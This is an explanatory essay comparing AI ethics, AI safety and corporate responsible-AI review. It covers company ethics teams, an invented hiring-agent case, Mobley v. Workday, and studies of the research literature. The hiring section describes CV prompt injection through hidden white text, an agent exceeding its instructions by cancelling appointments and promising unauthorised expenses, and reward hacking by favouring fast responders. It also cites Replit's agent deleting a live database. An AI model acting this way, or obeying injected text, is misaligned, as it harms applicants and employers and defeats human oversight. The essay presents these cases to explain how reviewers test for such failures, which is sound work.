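The companies replied that they were spreading the work rather than ending it. At Microsoft this is at least partly true. The Office of Responsible AI survived, and the 2024 edition of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* says the company's "responsible AI community" grew from 350 people to over 400 in the second half of 2023. By early 2025 it had more than 540, over half of them full-time. Microsoft itself defines who belongs to this community, which includes engineers and policy staff. Still, a programme purely for show would probably not have grown after the publicity faded. The kind of work may have changed more than the amount. The lost team had helped designers imagine what could go wrong before a product existed, whereas much of the present programme checks products against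 requirements.

NPR reported in May 2025, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. Meta said that people would still assess new and complex issues. That August, Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for chatbots, which had permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, which is worse than a company ignoring its reviewers.

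Twitter, by then called X, became part of Musk's AI company xAI in 2025. That July, xAI's chatbot, Grok, posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler on X, shortly after an update that, according to Stanford HAI, relaxed its safety filters. The dismissals of 2022 do not clearly explain these posts, because Chowdhury's team had worked on a different company's systems and might not have been able to prevent the update.

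### Products that reviewers changed or stopped

Internal reviews sometimes change what companies build or sell. In 2021 Chowdhury's team confirmed users' suspicions that Twitter's photo-cropping software favoured white people over Black people, and women over men. Twitter largely stopped using it and let people choose how their pictures appeared. The same year, Reuters reported that a Google committee had turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend money to, because the committee feared the AI would discriminate. IBM had also refused a client's request for an advanced face-recognition system.

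Microsoft has given up business too. Eric Horvitz, who helped found its ethics committee, said in 2018 that the committee's advice had cost the company significant sales, though he didn't identify them. Smith later described Microsoft's refusal to supply a Californian police force that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over. The company had concluded that the system would lead officers to wrongly detain women and members of minorities more often than other people. In 2022, after a review under its Standard, Microsoft withdrew features that claimed to infer people's emotions, gender and age from their faces. A programme that existed only for publicity would have avoided these losses.

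More recent cases mostly involve changes to products. Microsoft describes Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. Reviewers worried that it would add findings that weren't in the report or omit some that were. The team made the feature run only when a radiologist asks for it, and a draft can't be filed without the radiologist's approval. By the end of a public trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged, which is reassuring only if they read them carefully. Microsoft also added a filter to Copilot Voice, which talks to users, to stop it from imitating somebody's voice. Before releasing an image generator in 2025, staff found that a request for "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children, even though the request didn't mention them. They made the filters stricter and accepted that these would also block some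 harmless pictures.

Outsiders still catch problems that reviewers miss or allow. In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a feature that would take frequent screenshots of a user's screen and make them searchable. Security researchers soon showed how easily an intruder could read the stored data, and Microsoft postponed the launch, strengthened the feature's security and made it optional.

Most publicly known outright refusals date from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the products in Microsoft's recent case studies all shipped. This may be because reviewers now get involved earlier and fix problems before a refusal is needed, or because refusing has become much more expensive. Companies could help settle the question by publishing how many products their reviewers have rejected, and why.

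## One hiring system examined three ways

Whether a reviewer rejects a product depends partly on which of the three agendas she works in. The following example is invented. Larkfield, a delivery company, gets more applications for its depot jobs than its managers can read, so it rents an agent from a software vendor, which built it on another company's frontier model. The agent reads each application, decides who advances, writes to the applicants and books interviews in the managers' calendars. After a trial at one depot, Larkfield asks an ethics reviewer, a safety reviewer and a responsible AI officer whether to use it everywhere. (A real company might give all three jobs to one overworked person.)

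### Who gets an interview

During the trial, 100 people from each of two ethnic groups applied. The agent advanced 30 from group A and 18 from group B. The ethics reviewer divides the lower selection rate by the higher one and gets 0.6.

She compares this with the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which American federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure works against a group. Larkfield's agent was six people short of that threshold, since 24 from group B would have given a ratio of exactly 0.8.

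A ratio of 0.6 is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove discrimination. If both groups had the same chance of advancing, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in 20. If three of ten applicants advanced from one group and two of ten from the other, the ratio would be 0.67, but one more person advancing from the second group would close the gap. The rule can also miss real differences. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 applicants advance from one group and 2,550 of 10,000 from another. The ratio is 0.85, which passes, but a gap of 450 people would almost never occur by chance. The Guidelines therefore let agencies disregard a low ratio that comes from small numbers, and act on a higher one if the gap is statistically and practically significant.

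Wording matters too, as it did in Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem. The agent rejected 70 people from group A and 82 from group B, so a reviewer who counts rejections gets a ratio of 0.85, which looks acceptable.

The ratio also doesn't show why fewer people from group B advanced. The rule is a loose version of demographic parity, so it doesn't account for who could do the job. Perhaps more people in group A had the forklift licence that the job requires, or perhaps the agent preferred people with no gaps in their employment, which may have little to do with moving parcels. An article on the legal site Mondaq explains that, under the Guidelines, an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact must do a formal validation study to show that the procedure is related to the job. The law firm Ogletree describes adverse-impact analysis as a way to measure whether outcomes differ, not as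 a theory of discrimination in itself. Equal rates wouldn't show that the agent was fair either, because it could advance the right number of people from group B while passing over the best qualified.

The reviewer can get closer to a cause by sending the agent pairs of applications that are identical except for the names. Researchers who did this with language models got conflicting results. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan found in 2024 that models favoured names associated with white people in 85 per cent of their tests. A year later, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that newer models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with differences of up to 12 per cent in interview rates. Instructions not to discriminate had seemed to work in simple tests but failed once the researchers added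 realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an order to accept only the top 10 per cent. The models could also infer race from the college a candidate had attended. So the reviewer shouldn't assume she knows which group the agent will favour, and she should test it with Larkfield's own advertisements and instructions.

Whatever the ratio, she also asks whether the applicants knew that software would judge them, and whether they could refuse without losing their chance of a job. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, a lawsuit over whether an AI company's scores of applicants count as consumer reports, as credit reports do. If they do, applicants would gain rights to see and dispute what the company reports about them. Larkfield's applicants can't dispute anything yet, because nobody reads replies to the rejection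 email.

The reviewer may also ask whether Larkfield should automate this decision at all. The managers reply that one of them will approve every list, but this is weaker protection than it sounds because people can adopt an AI's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between candidates, some with simulated AI recommendations. People who had no AI, or an unbiased one, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, people favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time. Returning to human screening might not be fair either. For a study published in 2022, Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to large American employers. Applicants with distinctively Black names were about 2 percentage points less likely to hear back.

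### What else the agent could do

The safety reviewer is less interested in the 48 people who advanced than in what else the agent could have done. The vendor sells it as a recruitment assistant, but the underlying model can also write code, search the web and imitate a manager's style. How much of this matters at Larkfield depends on what the agent can access. It needs to know when managers are free, but the vendor's standard settings also let it read their email, which it doesn't need to do.

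He asks the agent to book 20 interviews when the managers have only 15 free slots. The agent should report the shortage. If it cancels someone's medical appointment to make room, it has exceeded its instructions, even if Larkfield would be pleased with the number of interviews.

He also looks for reward hacking. Larkfield judges the agent by the share of interviews that go ahead as planned, and the agent could raise this figure by favouring applicants who answer messages within minutes. Those applicants are less likely to be working a shift or looking after children. If more people in group B work shifts or look after children, favouring fast replies could explain the ethics reviewer's ratio, in which case both reviewers would have found the same fault.

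Applicants may try to manipulate the agent as well. An applicant can add a line to a CV in white text on a white page, telling the software to rank them first. A manager who opens the file won't see this line, but the software extracts all the text and passes it to the model together with Larkfield's instructions, and the model may then follow the hidden instruction. The staffing company ManpowerGroup told the *New York Times* in 2025 that it was finding hidden text in about 100,000 CVs a year, roughly 10 per cent of those it scanned with AI. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025), Honglin Mu and colleagues report that some types of hidden instruction succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. Warning the models about hidden instructions helped only a little and made them wrongly reject more applicants.

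An agent is more exposed than a program that only scores applicants, because hidden instructions could also make it send other applicants' details to a stranger. The reviewer plants both kinds of instruction in test applications. He then stops the agent halfway through a batch of emails to check that somebody at Larkfield can cancel the remaining messages and revoke its access without calling the vendor.

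### Who answers for it

The responsible AI officer begins by asking who owns the system. The personnel department signed the contract, the IT department created the agent's accounts, the vendor wrote most of its instructions, and another company trained the model. She wants one named manager with the power to switch the system off. She also has to find out which legal category the system falls in, because this determines much of the paperwork. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, software that filters job applications is generally "high-risk".

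She tests the records by picking a rejected applicant and trying to explain the decision six months later. She would need the application, the score, Larkfield's settings, the version of the model and the name of the person who approved the list. If the vendor has since changed the model and the old version wasn't recorded, nobody can repeat the decision.

In 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry used the password "123456" to get into the system behind Olivia, a Paradox.ai chatbot that talks to people applying for jobs at McDonald's. They could have accessed up to 64 million records. Paradox.ai said the login belonged to a test account that nobody had used since 2019 and that the company should have closed. A list of accounts and their owners might have revealed this account, which an audit of selection rates would have missed.

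| | Ethics reviewer | Safety reviewer | Responsible AI officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | Groups of applicants and the hiring process around the agent | The model, its instructions and everything it has access to | Larkfield, its suppliers and their contracts |
| Test | Compare selection rates; change the names on identical applications | Hidden text, impossible tasks, a shutdown halfway through | Trace one rejection back to a responsible person |
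| Idea of success | Applicants get a fair chance and can contest a rejection | The agent keeps to its instructions under pressure, and people can stop it | Larkfield can explain its decisions and show that it obeyed the law |
| Audience | Applicants, hiring managers, regulators | The vendor, the model's developer, security staff | The board, regulators, courts |
| Remedy | Change the criteria, add an appeal, or don't automate | Remove permissions, filter applications, require approval for risky actions | Name an owner, keep records, rewrite the contract |

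### Mobley v. Workday

Several of these questions have come up in *Mobley v. Workday*, an American lawsuit over Workday's hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its screening tools and was rejected every time. According to PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit*, one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he had applied. Workday denies wrongdoing. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the company's position that its tools assess qualifications and its customers decide whom to reject.

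No court has decided whether the tools discriminate. The rulings so far are about who may sue and on what grounds. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let Mobley argue disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice falls more heavily on one group, regardless of intent. She also let applicants sue Workday as an "agent", meaning a party acting for the employers, but not as an employment agency, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so.

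On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked the judge to break up the age group as well. The hearing on both requests is set for 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

To win under the test in *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), the plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible, and show that the practice caused the disparity. A four-fifths calculation would not be enough, and the Uniform Guidelines don't cover age. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes,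 rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

If Workday is right about this, the comparison weakens the plaintiffs' case, because the employers that left the features off serve as a control group, though a very rough one. By the plaintiffs' figures, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting product in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. Most applications therefore end in rejection or silence anyway, and a tool could make an older applicant's chances noticeably worse without changing that pattern.

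The case also shows how hard it can be to get the records that Larkfield's officer wants. Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 people, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. The plaintiffs asked Workday for its customers' data on applicants, but a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that Workday did not control those data. Some customers the plaintiffs approached had told them to ask Workday. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report this in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, along with a June ruling that Workday can be directly liable under California law for its own part in the screening.

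The employer is still responsible. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, explains that the ruling on agents covers what Workday's AI does, not criteria that an employer chose itself. If a Larkfield manager tells the software to reject everyone without a forklift licence, Larkfield has to defend that rule. If the software ranks the remaining applicants by a method that nobody at Larkfield chose, the vendor may have to defend that method too.

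Meanwhile the federal government has turned against disparate-impact claims. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination, supported Mobley early in the case. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close all disparate-impact investigations. The following June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII, the main statute on job discrimination, is unconstitutional, and that the Uniform Guidelines are part of the problem. Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) says the opinion does not have the force of law and employers can still lose such cases. Mobley's age claim also rests on a different statute. The EEOC plans to rescind the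 Guidelines, but according to Ogletree it has only stated its intent so far. Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that the Supreme Court will consider a disparate-impact case that may affect employment law. With less federal enforcement, Larkfield's reviewer could still calculate her ratio, but the company would have less reason to fear the result.

### Three versions that divide the reviewers

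Suppose the agent advances 27 people from each group, so the ratio is 1, but takes actions nobody authorised. It cancels managers' meetings to fit in more interviews and promises applicants travel expenses that Larkfield doesn't pay. The ethics reviewer's figures look excellent. The safety reviewer rightly fails the agent even though the damage is small, because an agent that ignores one limit may ignore another. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. The responsible AI officer's verdict depends on whether the logs show what the agent did and whether anyone reads them.

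In another version, Larkfield has done all the paperwork. The agent has a named owner, an impact assessment, complete logs and a monthly report that gives a ratio of 0.6 each time. The safety reviewer has no complaint, because the agent does what Larkfield told it to. An officer who only checks whether the documents exist will approve it too. A better officer would ask who has to act on the ratio, and might find that no one is required to.

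Good records may at least help a rejected applicant prove her case, if she can get them. Workday has said publicly that it tests its tools for bias. Mobley asked for the test data, but the magistrate judge refused because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and the tests were done for legal advice. Maatman and colleagues, whose blog advises employers, recommend that companies put lawyers in charge of bias testing to keep the results privileged. Companies may test more honestly if opponents won't see the results. But the people with the most reason to want those results can't use them, and a company can advertise its testing without showing what it found.

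Finally, suppose the agent is fair, obedient and well documented, but its underlying model also runs an ordinary chatbot, where it gives a stranger detailed help with making a chemical weapon. The ethics reviewer and the officer would find no evidence of this at Larkfield, because it happened in another company's product. The safety reviewer would probably miss it too if he tested only the hiring agent, which the vendor has restricted to recruitment. He would have to read the developer's own test results, if the developer publishes them.

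Larkfield could move to a vendor that uses a different model, but the stranger would still have his chatbot. The developer would have to add the missing safeguard, or a government would have to make it do so.

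## What studies of published research show about the split

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly write different papers with different colleagues. Four recent studies help show how separate the two fields are. Roytburg and Miller looked at who writes papers with whom. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked whether papers from one field discuss the other. Silva and Oduro counted what the papers are about and whose harm they mention, and Bo and colleagues asked researchers what they think of studies that involve people.

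None of the four studies treats corporate responsible AI as a third group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use "responsible AI" as an umbrella term. People who review products inside companies mostly write assessments that outsiders never see, so a count of research papers would miss most of their work.

### Who writes papers with whom

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". Because keywords alone let in a lot of irrelevant work, they then used a language model to check titles and abstracts and discard papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

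Keywords also determined the labels. A paper with only safety keywords counts as purely safety, one with only ethics keywords as purely ethics, and the rest as mixed. An author's label depends on the combined keywords from all their papers.

The main measure is homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Suppose ten pairs of researchers have written papers together. In eight of the pairs, both researchers belong to the same camp, whether safety or ethics, so homophily is 80 per cent. If the camps were equally large and people chose co-authors at random, it would be about 50 per cent.

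Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, Roytburg and Miller found homophily of 83.1 per cent. The figures for each camp are lower, at 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics, because a cross-camp pair counts against both camps but only once in the total. (In the example, safety researchers belong to seven pairs, and five of those, or 71 per cent, are with each other.)

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 per cent as collaborations between people "exclusively focused" on one field, which is probably wrong for many of them. By the same scoring, 51 per cent of these 4,564 authors are mixed. A purely safety author and a purely ethics author cannot have written one of these papers together, because the shared paper would have given both of them the same keywords. Every cross-camp collaboration must therefore involve at least one mixed author, whom Roytburg and Miller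 presumably assigned to the nearer camp.

The labels also depend partly on the collaborations they are supposed to explain. When two people write a paper together, both get its keywords, so their labels become more alike. Two people who have published only with each other will always have the same label. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among authors at random, and the real network was significantly more divided than the shuffled ones. But shuffling also separates the labels from the shared papers that produced them, so this check can't show how much of the division comes from the labeling method.

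A useful comparison would be the same figure for two other neighbouring specialities, such as computer vision and language processing. If researchers in those fields also stay within their own speciality about four times out of five, ordinary specialisation could explain most of the result.

Roytburg and Miller also measured distance. If Ana has written a paper with Ben, and Ben has written one with Chloe, Ana is two steps from Chloe. Only 16.9 per cent of cross-camp pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels. This is a real difference but a fairly small one, and the figures within each camp complicate it:

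| Pairs of authors | Within three steps | Within five steps | Within seven steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Two ethics researchers | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One of each | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to have a link to a given safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. This looks more like one fairly well-connected field beside a looser collection of small groups than like two closed camps.

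The paper's other main claim is that a few people hold the two fields together. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors carry 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the camps, but they carry 86.4 per cent when the labels are shuffled. Almost all of this concentration would exist even if the labels meant nothing, because in most co-authorship networks a few prolific people connect everybody else. The gap is larger for the top 1 per cent of authors, who carry 58.0 per cent of the paths, against 52.9 per cent with shuffled labels. When Roytburg and Miller removed the hundred best-connected authors, the top 1 per cent's share fell to zero in both the real and the shuffled networks.

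Co-authorship is also a strict measure of contact between fields, because a safety researcher may regularly read ethics papers and use what she learns without ever writing one.

### Whether papers discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied the content of papers. Their ethics sample was all 1,775 papers that FAccT and AIES published from 2018 to July 2025. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they collected 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and from the work of 35 laboratories and other groups, along with some individual researchers. Much safety research appears as preprints, which their count includes and the other counts do not.

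A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. The first, for engagement, measures how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the two. A paper that never mentions the other field gets 1, one that cites it in passing gets 2, and one that makes it a major thread or the central topic gets 3 or 4. The second score, for integration, measures how far the paper joins the two fields' concerns. A paper that uses techniques from both without connecting them gets 2, while one that argues that a single problem belongs to both gets 3. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated 3 and 4 as high, which produces four modes:

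| Mode | Engagement | Integration | What the paper does | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Tries to discredit the other field's position | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Does not discuss the other field's position | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | Puts both fields' concerns side by side and avoids the tensions | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
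| Critical bridging | High | High | Works through the disagreements and looks for common problems | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |

Overall, 95.4 per cent of the papers are disengaged. The model gave low marks to any paper that left out the other field, whatever the reason, and was instructed not to count a shared topic alone as engagement. The scores therefore don't measure deliberate refusal to deal with the dispute, which is how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement. Most of these papers probably left out the other field because it was outside their subject. Someone who measures error rates in hiring software, for example, has little reason to discuss loss of control.

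Open attacks on the other field are rare, but ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to make them. Some ethics papers argue, for example, that fears about loss of control assume that AI systems work better than they often do. Seventy-five per cent of ethics papers never mention safety research, while 60 per cent of safety papers never mention ethics research. Among papers that do mention the other field, 5.5 per cent of the ethics papers are confrontational, compared with 0.9 per cent of the safety papers.

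These percentages represent 26 ethics papers and six safety papers, so judging a few papers differently could change the ratio a lot. The two collections also contain different kinds of writing. FAccT and AIES publish essays by lawyers and philosophers, who are expected to argue against other people's views, whereas a paper on training methods has little room for polemic. Safety researchers may be just as combative on forums such as LessWrong, where they conduct many of their arguments, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not include those forums.

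Even papers that deal with the other field seldom dismiss a danger outright. A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, coded how the 163 papers outside the disengaged group treated the risks and remedies they discussed. The papers endorsed about 71 per cent of these risks and remedies, accepted 26 per cent with qualifications, and contested 1.4 per cent. Nobody checked the model's coding against independent human judgement.

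Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did check the scores for engagement and integration. They scored 272 papers themselves, made up of all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes and 100 that it had called disengaged. A simple percentage of agreement would be misleading here, because nearly all papers belong in one category. Two coders who each marked 90 per cent of papers "disengaged" at random would still agree 82 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

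κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If those two coders agreed on 91 per cent of papers, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

Agreement between the model and the human coders was mediocre at first, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where the scores differed, the coders read the model's reasons and changed their own scores if convinced. Kappa then rose to 0.68 and 0.62. These higher figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the coders had by then seen the model's scores, which they were supposed to be checking.

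The check also covered only about 3 per cent of the disengaged papers. If the model had wrongly labelled 2 per cent of those papers as disengaged, about 67 more would be added to the 163. Disengagement would still be by far the most common mode, but the comparison between the rare modes could change considerably.

There is some evidence that the fields are coming closer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the language of the two collections year by year and found it growing more similar, mainly because the language of safety papers had become more like that of ethics papers. They suggest that the subjects may be converging, but also that researchers may all be using the same AI tools to write.

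### Whose harm the papers mention

Silva and Oduro began with the cultural theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as if he were humanity in general, and that it defined Black and Indigenous people as less than human to justify slavery and colonialism. Silva and Oduro think AI safety repeats this mistake. Researchers who want to save humanity have to decide which harms are catastrophes. Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety researchers reserve that word for harms that would reach the privileged, and treat harm to Black people as "bias", however severe it is.

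They drew three predictions from this argument and stated in advance what would count against each of them:

- Research on racial harm would not spread through the main technical conferences as safety research grew there.
- Safety researchers would rarely use evidence from people, audits or systems in use, which is how other researchers have documented harm to Black communities.
- Papers would describe racial harm as an ethics problem and not a safety problem, even when a safety measure caused it.

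To test them, Silva and Oduro collected 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. A language model screened every title and abstract, and another version of the model examined the 8,374 papers that passed. This left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent). That year it passed the number of ethics papers, which was 1,213. Ethics papers nearly quadrupled in number as the conferences expanded, but their share stayed between 5 and 7 per cent.

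All three predictions held. Of the 254 papers that dealt substantially with race, 55 per cent appeared at three ethics conferences that publish only 2.5 per cent of all the papers. About 94 per cent of safety papers relied on automated metrics, while roughly 1 per cent studied people and 0.4 per cent audited a system. Only three of the 254 papers on race used safety vocabulary to describe the harm. Only eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

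Ethics abstracts mention harm to people or social groups far more often than safety abstracts do, at 78 per cent compared with about 11 per cent. Safety researchers tend to describe problems with a model's behaviour, such as failing to withstand an attack, and 37 per cent of their abstracts name no harm at all.

Silva and Oduro's best example is filters and training methods meant to stop models from producing abusive language. Several papers found that these measures harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. All of those papers presented the result as ethics research, but a safety measure that hurts the people it is supposed to protect is surely a failure of safety in the ordinary sense.

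Some of the other evidence is less convincing. Under the coding rules, a mention of "harmful content" or catastrophic risk does not by itself count as harm to people, so a paper about preventing a chatbot from helping to make a nerve agent could be among the 89 per cent of safety papers coded as mentioning no harm to people. Interpretability, which makes up about a third of the safety papers, also lowers the figure, because it is mostly basic research and only 2 per cent of it mentions harm to people. Without it, the safety share would rise from 11 to about 16 per cent, still far below 78 per cent.

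Under the rules, most research on social bias in language models also counts as ethics, unless a paper treats the bias mainly as a safety problem. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this makes part of their result true by construction, so they also looked at vocabulary and at where papers appeared, neither of which depends on the label. These are better tests, although a researcher may call racial harm "bias" because that is the usual word, not because they think it less serious than a catastrophe.

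Only 28 safety papers, 1.3 per cent of the field's papers in this count, were mainly about controlling models that might work against their overseers, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. These are the dangers that people in AI safety most often talk about in public. Their true share of safety research is certainly higher. Laboratories publish much of this work as preprints, blog posts and reports, which Silva and Oduro did not collect. They also gave each paper only one main topic, so a paper that tested whether a model would help with weapons could be among the 422 on red-teaming.

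This number also fits poorly with their explanation. Most of the papers are about improving how models behave or finding out how they work. If safety researchers overlooked Black people because they cared only about catastrophes that threaten the privileged, we would expect many papers about those catastrophes. Engineers' preference for problems they can measure on a computer explains the pattern at least as well as Wynter's theory does. That preference explains the companies' frontier safety frameworks less well, because people drew up lists of unacceptable harms for them and, in most cases, left out discrimination.

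People who work on catastrophic risk would reply that they rank harms by how many people could die, and that an engineered epidemic would kill Black people too. Silva and Oduro answer that someone still has to decide which harms to rank. A harm that accumulates over generations, as racism does, is easy to leave out of a list of sudden disasters. This seems right, but it is an argument about which harms to count, and classifying more abstracts can't settle it.

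The coding was fairly reliable. A model from another company agreed with the first one on 98 per cent of decisions about whether to keep a paper, with a kappa of 0.89. Kappa was 0.70 for mentions of harm to people, but only 0.46 for whether safety or ethics was a real aim of a paper or just a side note, so the totals for each field are less certain. One of the two researchers settled 131 disagreements between the models and sided with the original labels in 96. Nobody checked for mistakes that both models made, and a paper that discussed race only in its main text would not have shown up.

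### What researchers say about studying people

Counting papers can't show why safety researchers so rarely study people. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 of them. They did not ask anyone to choose between safety and ethics. Respondents described their main area as technical (32), sociotechnical (26), governance (25) or normative (10), meaning philosophy and ethical theory.

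The survey described four risks: programmers losing their skills to AI assistants, smaller languages dying out, biased decisions in courts, hospitals and hiring, and human extinction. Ratings of how serious these risks were did not differ significantly between disciplines, even between technical and sociotechnical researchers on extinction and bias. The only clear disagreement was that governance researchers thought the risks more imminent than other researchers did.

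Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the two fields together. People who think either field is a waste of time would be less likely to attend, so the results probably make the community look more united than it is.

The disciplines did disagree about methods. Respondents rated the usefulness of approaches that involve people, such as trying out a feature with users, and approaches that don't, such as building an automated benchmark. For a serious risk that already exists, sociotechnical researchers rated the approaches involving people about 0.74 points higher than the others on a five-point scale, while technical researchers rated them about 0.42 points higher. Both preferences shrank by a third of a point for future risks, which is reasonable because researchers can't interview people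 about harm that hasn't happened to them yet. This left technical researchers almost indifferent between the two kinds of approach in the case of extinction.

Technical researchers also collaborated least with other disciplines. But people in every discipline said they would like to do more research with human subjects, so indifference among technical researchers doesn't fully explain the shortage.

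The interviews suggest other reasons. One researcher estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. After losing a grant, another dropped a planned study that would have used methods from neuroscience to examine how people interact with AI, because it would have cost about $300,000. A doctoral student described slipping social questions they cared about into work that would still look like ordinary AI research to an adviser. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she feared colleagues would think she was there only to do "woman" research.

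Money and status may therefore keep the fields' methods apart even where people agree about the risks. The evidence is thin because it comes from a few interviews with people who were probably already interested in human research. Only seven of the 93 survey respondents worked in industry, and over 90 per cent worked in North America or Europe. Bo and colleagues also disclose that they all do research with human subjects, so they have a professional interest in seeing it valued.

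### How the definitions shape the results

Silva and Oduro found 4,317 papers that Roytburg and Miller had also classified, and compared the labels. The table shows where each of Roytburg and Miller's categories ended up:

| Roytburg and Miller's category | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
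| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

Roytburg and Miller largely agree with Silva and Oduro about which papers count as ethics, but barely a quarter of the papers Roytburg and Miller count as safety meet Silva and Oduro's narrower definition. A method that helps an image classifier cope with blurry photographs, for example, could count as safety under the broad definition and reliability under the narrow one. Under the broad definition, safety and ethics researchers produced almost the same number of papers between 2020 and 2025. Under the narrow one, there were nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers, and safety overtook ethics only in 2025.

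Silva and Oduro, by contrast, define ethics broadly. They include 949 papers mainly about privacy, many of them at technical conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, where privacy accounts for almost half of the ethics papers. A reader who thinks of AI ethics as research on discrimination and accountability might not count a new encryption-like technique for training data as ethics. Without the privacy papers, safety's lead in 2025 would be much larger.

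Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh defined ethics papers by conference, counting everything at FAccT and AIES. Their collection therefore leaves out ethics papers at the technical conferences, which make up about two-thirds of all ethics papers by Silva and Oduro's count and whose authors are more likely to meet safety researchers. Their high figure for disengagement also depends on the rule that a shared topic does not count as engagement. The figure would have been lower if they had counted fairness papers that borrowed methods from alignment research.

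When Bo and colleagues let people describe themselves, 77 of the 93 identified with more than one area. Similarly, half of the regular authors in Roytburg and Miller's study are mixed. Both figures support the argument in *Views on AI aren't binary* that a simple division into two camps is a poor model of the debate. Researchers who sort every paper into safety or ethics can measure how far apart the two sets of papers are, but many of the people who wrote them belong to both fields.

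## Does attention to extinction draw attention from present harms?

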